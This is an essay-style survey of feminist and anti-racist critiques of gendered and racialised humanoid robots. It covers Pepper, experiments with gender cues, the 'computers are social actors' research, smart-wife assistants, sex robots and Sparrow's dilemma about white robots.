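# Gender and Racial Stereotyping in Humanlike Robots: The Feminist and Anti-Racist Critique

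## How a machine comes to be seen as having a gender or a race

Humanlike robots have some of a person's outward features, such as a head, arms, a face or a speaking voice. Companies have put them in shops, hospitals, schools and care homes, and researchers in human–robot interaction (HRI) run experiments on how people perceive, use and respond to them. A robot has no sex or ancestry, but people call many robots "he" or "she" and sometimes describe one as white, Black or Asian. Feminist and anti-racist scholars argue that designers encourage people to see robots this way, knowingly or not, and that the resulting machines reproduce stereotypes, such as that women are there to serve or that the future is white.

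A humanoid robot has some human body features. An android is a humanoid robot designed to look as much like a real person as possible, with skin, hair and a face. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, for instance, built one as a double of himself. Most humanoid robots, including Pepper, are much plainer.

### Pepper, a boy or a woman

The Japanese company SoftBank introduced Pepper in 2014. The robot is about 1.2 metres tall, with a glossy white shell, a tablet on its chest and a wheeled base instead of legs. SoftBank's robotics division describes it as gender neutral, according to *Should robots be gendered?*, a commentary on the robotics website Robohub. The commentator had found that Americans tend to see a female helper and Asians a boy, and guessed that the comic *Astro Boy*, whose hero is a robot boy, had something to do with it. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn,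 Steeds and colleagues, 2026) similarly states that people may take Pepper for a "boy" in Japan and a "woman" in the West. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than its frequent retelling suggests, because the commentary gives one person's impression and the paper says only that people "may" see Pepper this way.

Pepper's design could lead people to see the robot as either a woman or a young boy. Its narrow waist widens into a base rather like a long skirt, which suggests a woman. Its small stature and big round eyes suggest a child. Its high voice fits a woman and a young boy equally well, and its name, an English noun, gives little indication of either.

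When a robot's body does not suggest a gender, marketing and language can. Seaborn and colleagues point to marketing that gave Pepper different genders in different countries. English speakers who find "it" too cold have to choose another pronoun, while Japanese speakers can usually leave the pronoun out. But Japanese has several words for "I", some of which mark the speaker as male or female, so the word a talking machine uses for itself can give it a gender.

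Researchers who study Pepper have not agreed on its gender either. In *What Pronouns for Pepper?*, Seaborn and Frank (2022) systematically reviewed 75 studies involving the robot, recording the pronouns that researchers and participants used for it and other signs of gender, stated or unstated. The results were inconsistent and at times contradictory. The review found little evidence that researchers had gendered Pepper consciously, but some indication that they had influenced the gender participants gave it. This influence makes it hard to tell what Pepper's body conveys. If an experimenter introduces the robot as "she" and a participant then says "she", the answer may reflect the introduction more than the robot's body.

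### Gender cues and racial cues

A gender cue is a feature that leads people to read a robot as male or female. Gendering means attributing a gender to a robot, which both designers and users do. In *Robot's Gendering Trouble*, Perugia and Lisy (2023) call the designers' part encoding and the users' part decoding. The gender users perceive may differ from what designers intended, since designers may build in a cue without meaning to and users may find a gender that nobody intended.

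Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers, with a total of 3,902 participants, in which experimenters tried to make the same humanoid robot seem male to some people and female to others. These experiments provide a good list of gender cues. The counts below overlap because many experimenters changed several cues at once.

| Cue | Typical male and female versions | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Pitch of about 110 hertz; pitch of about 210 hertz | 28 |
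| Name | James and Mary; Nero and Nera | 16 |
| Face | Greyer or thinner lips; pinker or fuller lips, thinner eyebrows, rosier cheeks | 6 |
| Clothes | Bow tie or man's hat; pink ribbon, flower hair clip or pink earmuffs | 3 |
| Colour | Blue; pink | 3 |
| Hair | Short; long | 2 |
| Body shape | Waist nearly as wide as the hips; waist half as wide as the hips, with narrower shoulders | 2 |
| Pronouns | "He" or "she" for a robot named Taylor | 1 |

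The ranking reflects experimenters' convenience at least as much as what people notice. Most of the voices were the default male and female ones in commercial speech software, and changing a robot's voice file is far easier than rebuilding its torso. Seaborn and colleagues add cues that these experimenters rarely or never varied, including makeup, style of movement and the robot's occupation.

People can still see a robot as having a gender when its designers leave out gender cues. In one study in Perugia and Lisy's review, people attributed a gender to Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, even when the projector was off. In another experiment, participants rated a robot with no added cues as more male than the version in the man's hat.

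Racialisation, the corresponding term for race, means giving a robot, or reading into it, features that mark it as belonging to a human racial group. Possible cues include surface colour, facial features, hair, accent and name. Pepper's shell is white, though scholars dispute whether people take white plastic for white skin. Changing a robot's gender cues can also unintentionally change its racial cues. Judging from published pictures, Perugia and Lisy noticed that one team's "female" face for Furhat seemed to have whiter skin than the "male" one, as well as redder lips and bigger eyes. Researchers in such an experiment might vary race slightly while believing they are varying only gender.

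### Why people apply social categories to machines

People can call Pepper "she" without believing that Pepper is a woman. The usual explanation, known as "computers are social actors", comes from Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. It holds that people apply to computers, without thinking, the social rules they apply to each other. In a November seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) described experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) published the idea in *Computers are social actors*.

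In the experiment that bears most directly on gender, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people work with talking computers whose only suggestion of gender was the voice. One computer tutored each participant on technology and on love and relationships. A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the tutor's performance. Participants found the praise more convincing in a male voice. They also rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about relationships and less informative about technology than the male-voiced one. Afterwards, they all denied that the voice had made any difference and called the idea of stereotyping a computer ludicrous.

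Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves explained such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so a quick social response was the right one, and the brain has not had time to evolve a different one for machines. On their account, people respond this way even when they know the thing is a machine, because the response comes before that knowledge has any effect. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) likewise takes the participants' denials as a sign that the process is automatic.

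The evolutionary account predicts that thirty years of living with computers should not change how people respond to them, and this prediction has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated an early experiment on politeness. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. In the original experiment, which had ten people in each condition, those who answered on the same machine rated it higher (an average of 5.6 against 4.5), much as people soften their criticism to someone's face. Heyselaar tested 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. She suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, which would eventually happen with robots too.

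That seriously weakens the claim that everyone always responds to machines this way. It is less clear what it implies about gender, because Heyselaar tested politeness, not stereotyping, on a desktop computer that showed text and had no voice, face or name. She also acknowledges that participants today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite to both machines. Speech seems to be a stronger prompt than text, since synthetic speech gives people a stronger sense of a person even when they know it is artificial (*Disclosure By Design*, 2026). *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core idea as still valid, with possible limits for desktop computers. It therefore seems safe to make the more modest claim that humanlike cues, especially voices, often prompt social responses in people who know they are dealing with a machine.

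### Stereotypes, and what gender and race are

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like. Social psychologists commonly place such beliefs on two scales, warmth (whether a group seems friendly and well-meaning) and competence (whether it seems able). Many HRI researchers ask people to rate robots on the same two scales, or on the closely related scales of communion and agency.

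Stereotypes often rate a group high on competence and low on warmth, or the reverse. Men are commonly stereotyped as more competent and women as warmer, and *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) describes the same split for masculine and feminine machines. The psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues, who set out this two-scale model in 2002, found that Americans saw Asian people as competent but not warm. Designers can build such stereotypes into a machine's behaviour as well as its looks. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a female-presenting agent with a warmer or more deferential personality than its male counterpart.

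Critics of robot design mostly take their view of gender from the philosopher Judith Butler. Butler argues that gender is something people do repeatedly in how they dress, move and speak, and that the repetition creates the impression of a fixed inner self that was there all along. This account is controversial, particularly the argument that society constructs sex as well as gender. That dispute matters much less for robots, because a robot like Pepper has no sex, and whatever gender it has comes from people choosing, performing and interpreting signs. This is why Perugia and Lisy prefer to ask how roboticists "do" gender rather than which gender a robot has.

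Race is a social construction in a similar sense. People differ in skin colour and ancestry, but societies drew the boundaries between "white", "Black" and "Asian", often to justify conquest or slavery. These boundaries vary between societies, so the same person may count as Black in the United States but not in Brazil. The categories still affect where people live, what they earn and how the police treat them. A robot has no ancestry, but people can assign it a race based on its appearance or voice.

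Intersectionality is the view that gender, race, class and other categories combine into disadvantages that none of them explains alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, and one of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women, although those women were white. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine their sex and race claims. Tests that examine a robot's gender and race separately may likewise miss the effects of the combination. People might respond differently to a brown-skinned female android in a cleaner's uniform than to a white female one or a brown male one.

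### Three separate questions

The claim that gendered or racialised robots harm people raises at least three questions: whether people see a gender or a race in the robot, whether they then stereotype it, and whether that changes how they treat other people. Showing that one of these happens does not show that the next does, and there is less evidence for the later steps. Yet writers on the subject often move quickly from "people see this robot as a woman" to "this robot harms women".

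There is a good deal of evidence that people see machines as having a gender, and much less that they see them as having a race. Volunteers have rated how masculine, feminine or neutral they find each of the 251 robots in the Anthropomorphic Robot (ABOT) database, a catalogue of photographs of humanoid robots. But the evidence on gender has weaknesses. Perugia and Lisy warn that asking people about a robot's gender may lead them to assign one where they had seen none, and a third of the studies in the 2026 review by Seaborn and colleagues varied a machine's gender without measuring what participants saw.

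The evidence on whether people stereotype robots by gender is mixed. Perugia and Lisy conclude that gendering a robot mostly affects stereotyping and has little effect on whether people like or accept the robot. But people can evidently perceive a gender without it much affecting their judgments. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) showed 359 men, women and non-binary people nine computer-generated faces that earlier tests had established as masculine, feminine or neutral. The gender of the face alone made no significant difference to how warm, capable or likeable participants found it. Participants saw only faces on a screen, without bodies, voices or jobs, so the result may not apply to a robot that talks and works.

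Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, cite earlier evidence that an AI's assigned gender can influence people's behaviour, such as their willingness to donate money. Evidence about how people treat machines does not show how they treat women, however. Perugia and Lisy (2023) write that robot ethicists worry mainly that people's conduct towards robots will spread to their conduct towards humans. They list this among the gaps in the research and call for experiments that could test it.

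## The feminist case against gendered robots

Feminist scholars have criticised gendered machines since at least the 1990s. Most of their writing on robots relies on some version of a single argument, although few of them set it out in full. It has five steps:

1. Designers give a robot the gender that people associate with its job, such as a female receptionist or a male guard.
2. Users find the result familiar, and take to it more easily.
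3. Companies and the media repeat the pairing in product after product and picture after picture.
4. After enough repetition, the pairing comes to seem natural.
5. Women bear the cost, because people expect them to be as helpful and compliant as the machines.

Much of the feminist case is empirical. Researchers can survey enough robots to find how often designers match a robot's gender to its job, and run experiments to find whether users prefer the match. The claim that repeating these matches makes them seem natural starts from Butler's theory of gender, and whether robots have this effect still needs testing.

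The final step of the argument contains two claims that critics often treat as one. The first is that dealing with compliant female machines makes people treat women worse, which is a causal claim that needs data. The second is that building such a machine already demeans women, whatever anyone does afterwards. No study of users' behaviour would settle this second claim, so it needs a moral argument.

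### Haraway's cyborg and Robertson's robots

Much of this criticism grew out of a hope that machines might make ideas about gender less rigid. Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, expressed this hope in her essay *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* (1985). In *Agencies in Technology Design*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman recounts that the idea of the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, came out of cybernetics and had become an emblem of masculine and military projects by the 1980s. Haraway proposed that feminists take over the figure instead of rejecting it. If no clear line separates people from machines, then other supposedly natural lines, including the one between men and women, may be open to change. But she urged anyone studying people and machines to keep track of the human work that makes the machines function, because otherwise the workers are overlooked and the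 machine seems to run by magic.

Haraway gave later critics a standard for judging robots that look like women, though she was not writing about such robots. An engineer can give a robot almost any body, so humanlike robots might have been a chance to leave the usual genders behind. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, thinks Japanese engineers have mostly passed it up. In a 2010 article on what she called "robo-sexism" in Japan, she argued that humanoid robots are "the vanguard of posthuman sexism", a thesis the interviewer quotes in *Tomoko Tamari interviews Jennifer Robertson on Robo-Sexism in Japan*. By "posthuman" Robertson means a society in which people live closely with humanlike machines and use technology to enhance their own bodies. She objects to old ideas about men and women persisting unchanged in that society.

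Robertson, an ethnographer, wrote in *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) that over several years of fieldwork in Japan she had visited robotics laboratories and talked with roboticists, civil servants, company officials and consumers. She also read government data and the technical and popular literature in Japanese and English.

Two of the robots that Robertson (2016) describes in *An Oscar for Wakamaru* show how makers match a robot's gender to its job. Guard Robot D1, from the security company Alsok, is big, bulky and dark blue, like a police officer. Posy, from Flower Robotics, is slender and white, with puffy cheeks and a gauzy sleeveless dress. Its makers modelled it on a flower girl at a wedding and intended it to work as a receptionist, although it has no mouth. Robertson explains how such machines can have a gender by borrowing the term "cultural genitals" from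 Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna. The term refers to the clothes, gestures, postures and ways of speaking that people use every day to classify each other as male or female, usually without seeing anyone naked.

A design can also idealise women while seeming to copy them. A Japanese research institute presented the female android HRP-4C at a Tokyo fashion show in 2009. Its engineers took its dimensions from a database of young Japanese women and made its face by blending photographs of five female employees. At 158 centimetres, the robot is as tall as the average Japanese woman, but it weighs 43 kilograms, about ten less than she does. Robertson notes that its plastic shell accentuates its breasts and buttocks. The low weight may have made a walking robot easier to build, but that would not explain the shape of the shell.

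Wakamaru, a household companion robot from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, is a less clear case. Mitsubishi named it after a twelfth-century samurai, and its yellow body recalls samurai armour and the pleated skirt worn over a man's kimono. Almost all of Robertson's students in Michigan think it is female, because the shape reminds them of a petticoat. Mitsubishi's website used to call the robot "he", but since 2010 has described it as neither male nor female. Robertson wonders whether her own lectures and articles contributed to the change.

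These cases are good evidence that some designers match a robot's gender to its job, but they can't establish how many do, because Robertson chose the robots she found revealing. She also reports that buyers of PaPeRo, a canister-shaped childcare robot, decide its gender themselves when they name it.

### What customers want

An obvious defence of the designers is that they give people what they like. This defence is as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Robertson points out that the director of the play's robot factory says he makes female models because customers want waitresses, shop-girls and secretaries.

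The sociologist Yolande Strengers and the media researcher Jenny Kennedy accept much of this defence. Their book *The Smart Wife* examines devices that take over the domestic, caring and sexual work traditionally expected of wives. These "smart wives" include robots and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. An extreme case is Azuma Hikari, a Japanese hologram about 30 centimetres high that its makers call a "bride character". It greets its "master" when he comes home and messages him during the day asking him to come back early. According to Strengers (2020), in *Help or hindrance?*, companies choose female voices because most people find them comforting and the designers want a compliant, unthreatening character like a housewife in a 1950s sitcom.

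But *Male-Order Brides* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2020), an extract from the book, points out that the preference varies with the task. People like a female voice for housework or relationships, yet distrust one that gives driving directions. This fits the tutoring experiment by Nass and colleagues, in which the effect of a female voice also depended on the subject taught. If people prefer a voice that matches the task because of a stereotype, their preference cannot show that the stereotype is harmless. Strengers and Kennedy grant that feminine devices are familiar and easy to use, and ask what harm this does to society.

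The philosopher Inês Hipólito, the roboticist Katie Winkle and the gender scholar Merete Lie are more doubtful that customers want gendered robots. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they observe that researchers often measure acceptance by asking people to rate photographs or short videos, and these ratings may be a poor guide to how people would respond to a robot in use. They also cite experiments in which matching a robot's gender to its job made no difference, or a mismatch helped, and ask why designers should gender robots at all. This is a fair challenge to companies that assume the match is necessary, but it does not show that customers would be just as happy without it, and some probably would not be.

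Some of those customers are women. Strengers and Kennedy report that American women aged 18 to 35 are particularly keen on smart-home technology, and that some surveys find women more interested than men in voice assistants. Women may also gain the most from care robots, because they live longer and are more likely to develop dementia. This does not show that women want the devices to be feminine, but some surely do, and it would be odd for feminists to tell them they are mistaken about their own taste.

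Strengers replies that she objects to one type of femininity, "there to please others", which companies reproduce all over the world, and not necessarily to femaleness itself. A woman could therefore enjoy a feminine robot and still agree with her. But the reply also shifts the criticism to the market as a whole. If the problem is that its robots are so alike, it is hard to say what is wrong with any single pleasant, female-voiced robot, or which company should change first.

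### How the pairing comes to seem natural

Siri reached nearly 150 million iPhones in the year after its 2011 launch. Strengers and Kennedy argue that one company, with little input from women, thereby shaped what people around the world expected of an assistant. Fiction also supplies models. Rosie, the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, helped inspire the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and many owners name theirs Rosie.

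News pictures of robots also repeat gender stereotypes, although they do not present the typical robot as a woman who serves. In *Si los robots no tienen género, ¿por qué siguen reproduciendo estereotipos?* (2026) ("If robots have no gender, why do they keep reproducing stereotypes?"), Iliana Ferrer of the Autonomous University of Barcelona describes a study in which she and her colleagues analysed almost 400 online news items about robots. The items dated from 2006 to 2026 and were found through searches in seven Latin American countries. Robots with feminine features tended to look ultra-realistic, with narrow waists, prominent lips, long eyelashes and makeup, and they appeared in homes more often than masculine ones did. Masculine robots were much more common overall, but readers might still have learned to associate female robots with the home. Ferrer acknowledges that the study cannot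 show who chose the designs or why.

To explain how a frequent form comes to seem natural, Suchman applies Butler's idea of repeated performance to objects. She suggests that people recognise a new machine because it repeats a form they already know, and each repetition makes the form more familiar. This would explain how a designer with no particular views about women might still produce a robot maid, since reusing a familiar figure helps people see at once what the robot is for.

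Suchman's most distinctive contribution is her argument, in *Figuring Service in Discourses of ICT* (2003), that builders of intelligent machines have mostly copied one picture of a person, the rational individual who acts alone. They have neglected the bodily skill and constant mutual adjustment that even a simple conversation requires. People often have to make up for what the machines lack. In *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), Suchman discusses a video of visitors talking to Mertz, a sociable robot in a lobby at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers who built Mertz wanted to know how well it recognised faces and words, but Suchman noticed how hard the visitors worked to make themselves cartoonish enough for the robot to respond.

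Suchman also argues that a robot cannot resemble a human in general. Anything that passes as human will carry marks of class, gender and nationality, at least in how it speaks. Engineers therefore have to pick someone to imitate, and she finds that they often pick a servant. Her main example is Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's comic stories, who anticipates his employer's wishes and whose name a search engine adopted. Jeeves is a man, so the ideal servant is not always female, and Suchman's criticism is as much about class as about gender.

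The class criticism draws on the literary scholar Alexandra Chasin, who wrote in 1995 about how people associate women, servants and machines. Chasin argued that presenting machines as servants supports the idea that some class of beings ought to serve. It also hides the people who still do the work, including programmers and the factory workers who make the chips. She observed that household electronics in the United States had multiplied alongside domestic workers instead of replacing them. Since most domestic workers are women, this harms women whether or not the machine looks female.

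Hipólito and colleagues examine the act of designing robots rather than the robots themselves. They start from enactivism, the philosophical view that thinking is a living being's active, bodily interaction with its surroundings. The radical version they favour adds that concepts such as "woman" get their meaning from a community's shared practices. On this view, robot design is itself a cultural practice, and values enter it when a team decides which problems deserve a solution, long before anyone picks a voice for the robot.

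The authors connect this with the "male gaze", a term from film theory for showing women from a masculine point of view, as objects for someone else's use or pleasure. They also argue that designers should treat a robot's embodiment as a practice and not just as an artefact. The meaning of a feminine body depends on the robot's position among the people around it, so the same machine could mean one thing while taking orders in a kitchen and another while teaching engineering.

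On this account, it matters who designs the robots. Strengers and Kennedy report that men held more than 75 per cent of American programming jobs in 2017 and made up 85 per cent of Facebook's AI research staff and 90 per cent of Google's. Such teams plausibly build their own assumptions into their products. But the figures alone do not show that mixed teams would design differently, and a mixed team would still sell to the same customers.

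Suchman also writes that repetition can destabilise a form as well as establish it, and Hipólito and colleagues stress that users reinterpret the things they own. If repetition can either strengthen or weaken a stereotype, we cannot tell from theory which it has done with robots. Researchers would have to find out whether people who live with obliging female-voiced machines come to see female service as more natural than they did before.

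### Who bears the cost

Strengers and Kennedy make a direct causal claim that the way people treat their devices is "reflected back in how we treat people in general", and women in particular. Owners swear at feminine devices and, when the devices malfunction, call them ditzy, an old insult to women. When Strengers interviewed people in their homes about smart technology, a voice assistant sometimes interrupted, and the residents often apologised for the female robot, calling it glitchy or not as clever as they had hoped. She was struck that they blamed the female character instead of the company that made it. However, these were comments about a machine, and they do not show that the residents thought any less of women.

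Rachel Maines, a historian of technology, finds a great deal in *The Smart Wife* about what might happen and very little about how to measure what has happened. In her review of the book, she notes that people shouted at their household equipment long before it could answer, and that her father-in-law, a millwright, was certain that machinery ran better when he swore at it. Rudeness to subordinates is not new either. Maines is right about the evidence, but her examples do not show that the worry is unfounded, because it concerns machines with a woman's voice or name, and her father-in-law's machines had neither.

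Maines also asks whether anyone can exploit a robot. If a sex robot can be a victim, why not a robot that builds cars? Most feminist critics can agree that neither is a victim, because their concern is with women. Critics can also express that concern by treating robots as a medium, like film or advertising. In *Do Robots Have Sex?*, Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023) call for a "robot media ethics" to address the questions that gendered robots raise. If a hospital had only female nursing robots and only male surgical ones, patients might learn something false about women, even though no robot had suffered. Whether they would is again an empirical question. But one can also object to what the hospital's choice expresses, just as one can object to a demeaning poster without knowing how many people it persuaded.

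Robertson describes how public policy could harm women without anyone's attitudes changing. In 2007 the Japanese government introduced Innovation 25, a plan for life in 2025 that earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Japan's birth rate was about 1.3 children per married woman, and its politicians were reluctant to admit immigrants. According to Robertson's article in The American Interest, the government predicted that household robots would free women to have more children. The robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi expected well over half of future humanoids to be female.

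Robertson objects that the plan for housework robots took for granted that housework and childcare belong to women, and used robots to avoid changing anything else. A Japanese women's association had blamed the low birth rate on long working hours, expensive education and a lack of public childcare. The share of women in the labour force had fallen from 55 per cent in 1965 to 49 per cent in 2006. Robertson later called this use of robots "retro-tech", which she describes in *Looking Ahead by Going Back* as using future technology to "salvage a traditional status quo".

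This is better evidence of what officials wanted than of what robots did. The article repeated a forecast that every Japanese household would probably own a robot by 2016, which did not happen. Mitsubishi sold a hundred Wakamaru robots in 2005, at about $14,000 each, and closed most of its robotics division in 2009. If the plan left Japanese women worse off, it was probably because the money and attention could have gone to childcare or fairer jobs, though Robertson does not try to measure that.

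### Sex robots and epistemic injustice

*Automating Sexual Injustice* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives another argument that a robot's design can wrong women. The paper concerns female sex robots, life-sized figures with silicone skin and software that simulates arousal and pleasure. Bhardwaj argues that their makers commit epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. Fricker described two forms. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve, as when the police doubt a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their own experience. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" existed, for example, women who suffered it struggled to say what was wrong.

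Bhardwaj finds testimonial injustice in the way companies program the robots. Most of the machines simulate orgasm in response to penetration or on command, although research on women's experience indicates that other stimulation matters more for most women. The makers have followed pornography rather than women's reports. Bhardwaj overstates the contrast by citing Shere Hite's 1976 survey for the claim that intercourse leads to orgasm in fewer than 2 per cent of women. Hite's well-known figure for women who regularly reached orgasm that way was about 30 per cent, which is still a minority and so still supports the criticism.

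Fricker's concept is a less obvious fit. In her standard case a listener disbelieves a speaker, and nobody in Bhardwaj's account speaks to the designers and is disbelieved. But Fricker also allowed for people whom prejudice silences in advance, because nobody thinks to ask them, which describes the complaint about sex robots rather well. It also gives Bhardwaj a reply to the objection that a robot cannot be wronged. If the makers ignored what women know about their own bodies, they wronged those women when they designed the robot.

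In making the charge of hermeneutical injustice, Bhardwaj takes up what the legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu calls the "roboticization of consent", in which a user can override a robot's refusal with a voice command and so controls whether it refuses at all. Someone who gets used to a partner that never tires and never really says no may lose the means to understand consent between people. The paper adds that the available robot bodies are overwhelmingly white, thin and able-bodied, and that the sexual scripts are heterosexual, so disabled and LGBTQ+ people find nothing that reflects their intimate lives. The argument about consent depends on what users learn from the robots, and to support it Bhardwaj needs the same kind of evidence that Maines found missing from *The Smart Wife*.

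The paper reports no new data but suggests how to get some. Bhardwaj wants makers to base the robots' responses on sexual-health research, to design with and for a wider range of people, and to build in refusals that no user can override. Researchers could test users' knowledge of female anatomy before and after they use a robot, and compare them with a control group. Auditors could check whether any command overrides a refusal.

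Bhardwaj concedes that all this would be difficult. Collecting data about people's sexual experience raises serious ethical problems, particularly with marginalised groups, and would require lasting consent procedures and a way to withdraw. Interfaces that adapt to disabled or neurodivergent users could expose those users' vulnerabilities. Refusals that cannot be switched off may reduce companies' sales, and almost no regulation would require them. Bhardwaj also accepts that better design could not bring about fairness without privacy standards and accountability to the communities concerned.

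The paper also generalises about "current" sex robots from other people's descriptions of them. Locatelli's *Rethinking 'Sex Robots'* criticises earlier work for treating sex robots as if they were all the same and neglecting other sexual technology that makers gender as female. Bhardwaj's account is open to the same criticism, and an audit of the products on sale would be a good way to answer it.

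## The anti-racist case and the whiteness of robots

The whiteness that Bhardwaj criticised in sex robots is common among humanoid robots. Nao, a smaller robot that many HRI researchers use, has a white shell like Pepper's. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks designers have no easy way to correct this, because robots in other colours could do as much harm. He sets out the problem in *Robotics has a race problem* (2019) and, for an audience of engineers, in *Do robots have race?* (2019).

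### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow starts from evidence that people will name a robot's race when experimenters ask, and that they often agree on the answer. He argues that if race is a social construction, a robot that most people classify and treat as white really is white. He compares this to a robot's legs, which everyone calls legs even though they are made of metal. Readers who reject this claim can still accept the rest of his argument, because the dilemma depends only on people seeing a race in the robot.

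Most humanoid robots are also white in colour. Of the 125 reasonably humanlike robots that Sparrow counted in the ABOT database, 90 were wholly or mostly white and three were mainly black or brown. If people see the white ones as white people, companies are filling shops and schools with artificial people who nearly all belong to one race. Sparrow extends to robots a familiar complaint about film and television, that members of minorities who rarely see themselves represented in public life find it harder to imagine themselves as equal citizens or as people in authority. A sociologist writing for Fast Company Middle East gives the example of Kaspar, a robot for children with autism. Its rubber skin is like a white person's, yet American children of colour now receive autism diagnoses at a higher rate than white children.

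Sparrow also objects to the obvious remedy of building robots that look Black, Brown or Asian as well. Because people build robots to serve, he concludes that a humanoid robot represents a person as a slave. Given the history of slavery, he thinks it especially bad to represent Black or Brown people in this way. Unlike many of the feminist critics, he distinguishes the effects such a robot might have on how we treat people from the disrespect it might express regardless of those effects. He says he has no space to argue for either objection, so this half of the dilemma depends on his work elsewhere.

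Sparrow also overstates how far robots resemble slaves. A robot that teaches a class or gives medical advice serves people much as a teacher or doctor does, and few viewers would take a Black doctor in a television drama as a picture of slavery. One of Sparrow's own examples supports this. Engineers in the United Arab Emirates built a robot with olive skin, a turban and a long grey beard, and named it Ibn Sina after the medieval Muslim philosopher. Sparrow reads it as a symbol of national pride. Robots in some roles therefore seem to avoid the problem, though robots that fetch and clean do not. He adds that a racially varied range of robots would still reinforce racism if the teaching robots were always white and the shoeshine robots always Black.

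Sparrow also worries that, because race affects whom people trust, a robot that patients see as white might do badly in a clinic with mostly African American patients, and that sending one to police a Black neighbourhood might look like a provocation. He suggests that designers may need robots of different races in different places. Somebody would then have to decide which race suits which users, and it would be worse if the robot sorted users by race itself. At a workshop on inclusive HRI, the HRI researcher Tom Williams (2022) argued that robots should not recognise or reason about people's race at all, even allowing for the risks of "colourblindness".

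The only solution Sparrow sees is to build robots that people struggle to assign a race. Designers could make them blue or green, or give up the human shape. He is not sure that colour would be enough, because people might see any humanoid servant that is not white as Black or Brown. An accent, a name or a job could also suggest a race, even if the robot's colour did not.

Giving up the human shape would probably work better, but social robotics would lose a good deal. Roboticists favour humanoid bodies because they suit homes and workplaces, and because people readily understand a robot that points, nods or looks sad. A robot that carries laundry could do without most of this, but one meant to comfort a patient or hold a child's attention could lose much of its usefulness. A blue humanoid would keep the gestures and cost almost nothing extra, so it seems sensible to test that first.

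### Forced labour and the white future

Sparrow thinks robots have two conflicting racial histories. The older one begins with Čapek's *R.U.R.*, in which a company manufactures organic workers who eventually rebel. The Czech word *robota* means forced labour, such as the work serfs owed their lords. Although Čapek did not give his robots dark skin, Sparrow says in Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* (2026) that they represented an "oppressed underclass of racialized workers".

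The play supports a reading about class better than one about race. Bohemian serfs were Europeans, and Sparrow grants in his paper for engineers that Čapek probably cared more about class than about the slave trade. The racial meaning came mainly from the United States, where writers used stories of robot uprisings to express fears of slave revolt. Here Sparrow relies on the literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei, who found that debates about whether robots could be conscious closely follow older debates about whether Africans had souls. In Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation*, Chude-Sokei quotes a prediction that the arrival of robots will feel like mass immigration from an unknown country. He finds it significant that such comparisons seem natural even to casual readers.

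In 1930 the American company Westinghouse built "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin and cotton overalls that caricatured a Black sharecropper. Its performances included having an apple shot off its head. The scholar Simone Browne argues that Rastus reassured white factory workers that they would keep their racial privilege even if machines threatened their jobs. Sparrow reasons that if black rubber could make Rastus Black, white plastic may make Pepper white. He admits that this is not proof. The comparison is loose because Rastus also had a caricatured face, a costume and a name that American audiences would have recognised as an insult.

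The later influence was science fiction, which for much of the twentieth century imagined a clean future of white and silver surfaces, inhabited mostly by white people. Engineers who grew up with these films and stories then built robots to match. Sparrow follows critics who think the absence of dirt in this future symbolises the absence of people of colour. Anyone can check who appeared in the films, but it is hard to say what would confirm this interpretation.

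As a result, Sparrow writes, modern robots have "White bodies but servile (read 'Black') souls". This complicates his dilemma, because if people judge a robot by its job and not its shell, they may already see Pepper as a Black or Brown servant, and a wider range of colours would not create the problem. He leaves it to experiments to show which history has more influence on people who meet a robot.

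### Three other accounts of race and machines

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, ask why people picture intelligent machines as white. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020) they consider robots, film characters, stock pictures and voice assistants. They searched Google for images of "artificial intelligence", using an anonymous browser so that their search history would not affect the results. The top results included two human hands and two humanoid robots, all white. Adding the word "robot" produced many more white machines. White actors also played the Terminator and the androids of *Blade Runner*, and voiced the computer HAL in *2001*.

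One explanation is that designers and film-makers, who are mostly white, treat their own bodies as the default. Cave and Dihal think this is only part of the answer, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as other races, as with Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, who is an East Asian stereotype. They suggest that people in white culture have long credited white people with intelligence, professional skill and power, and so imagine machines with these qualities as white. They also suggest that white robot servants let white people imagine a life of ease without the people of colour who now do much of the cleaning and caring.

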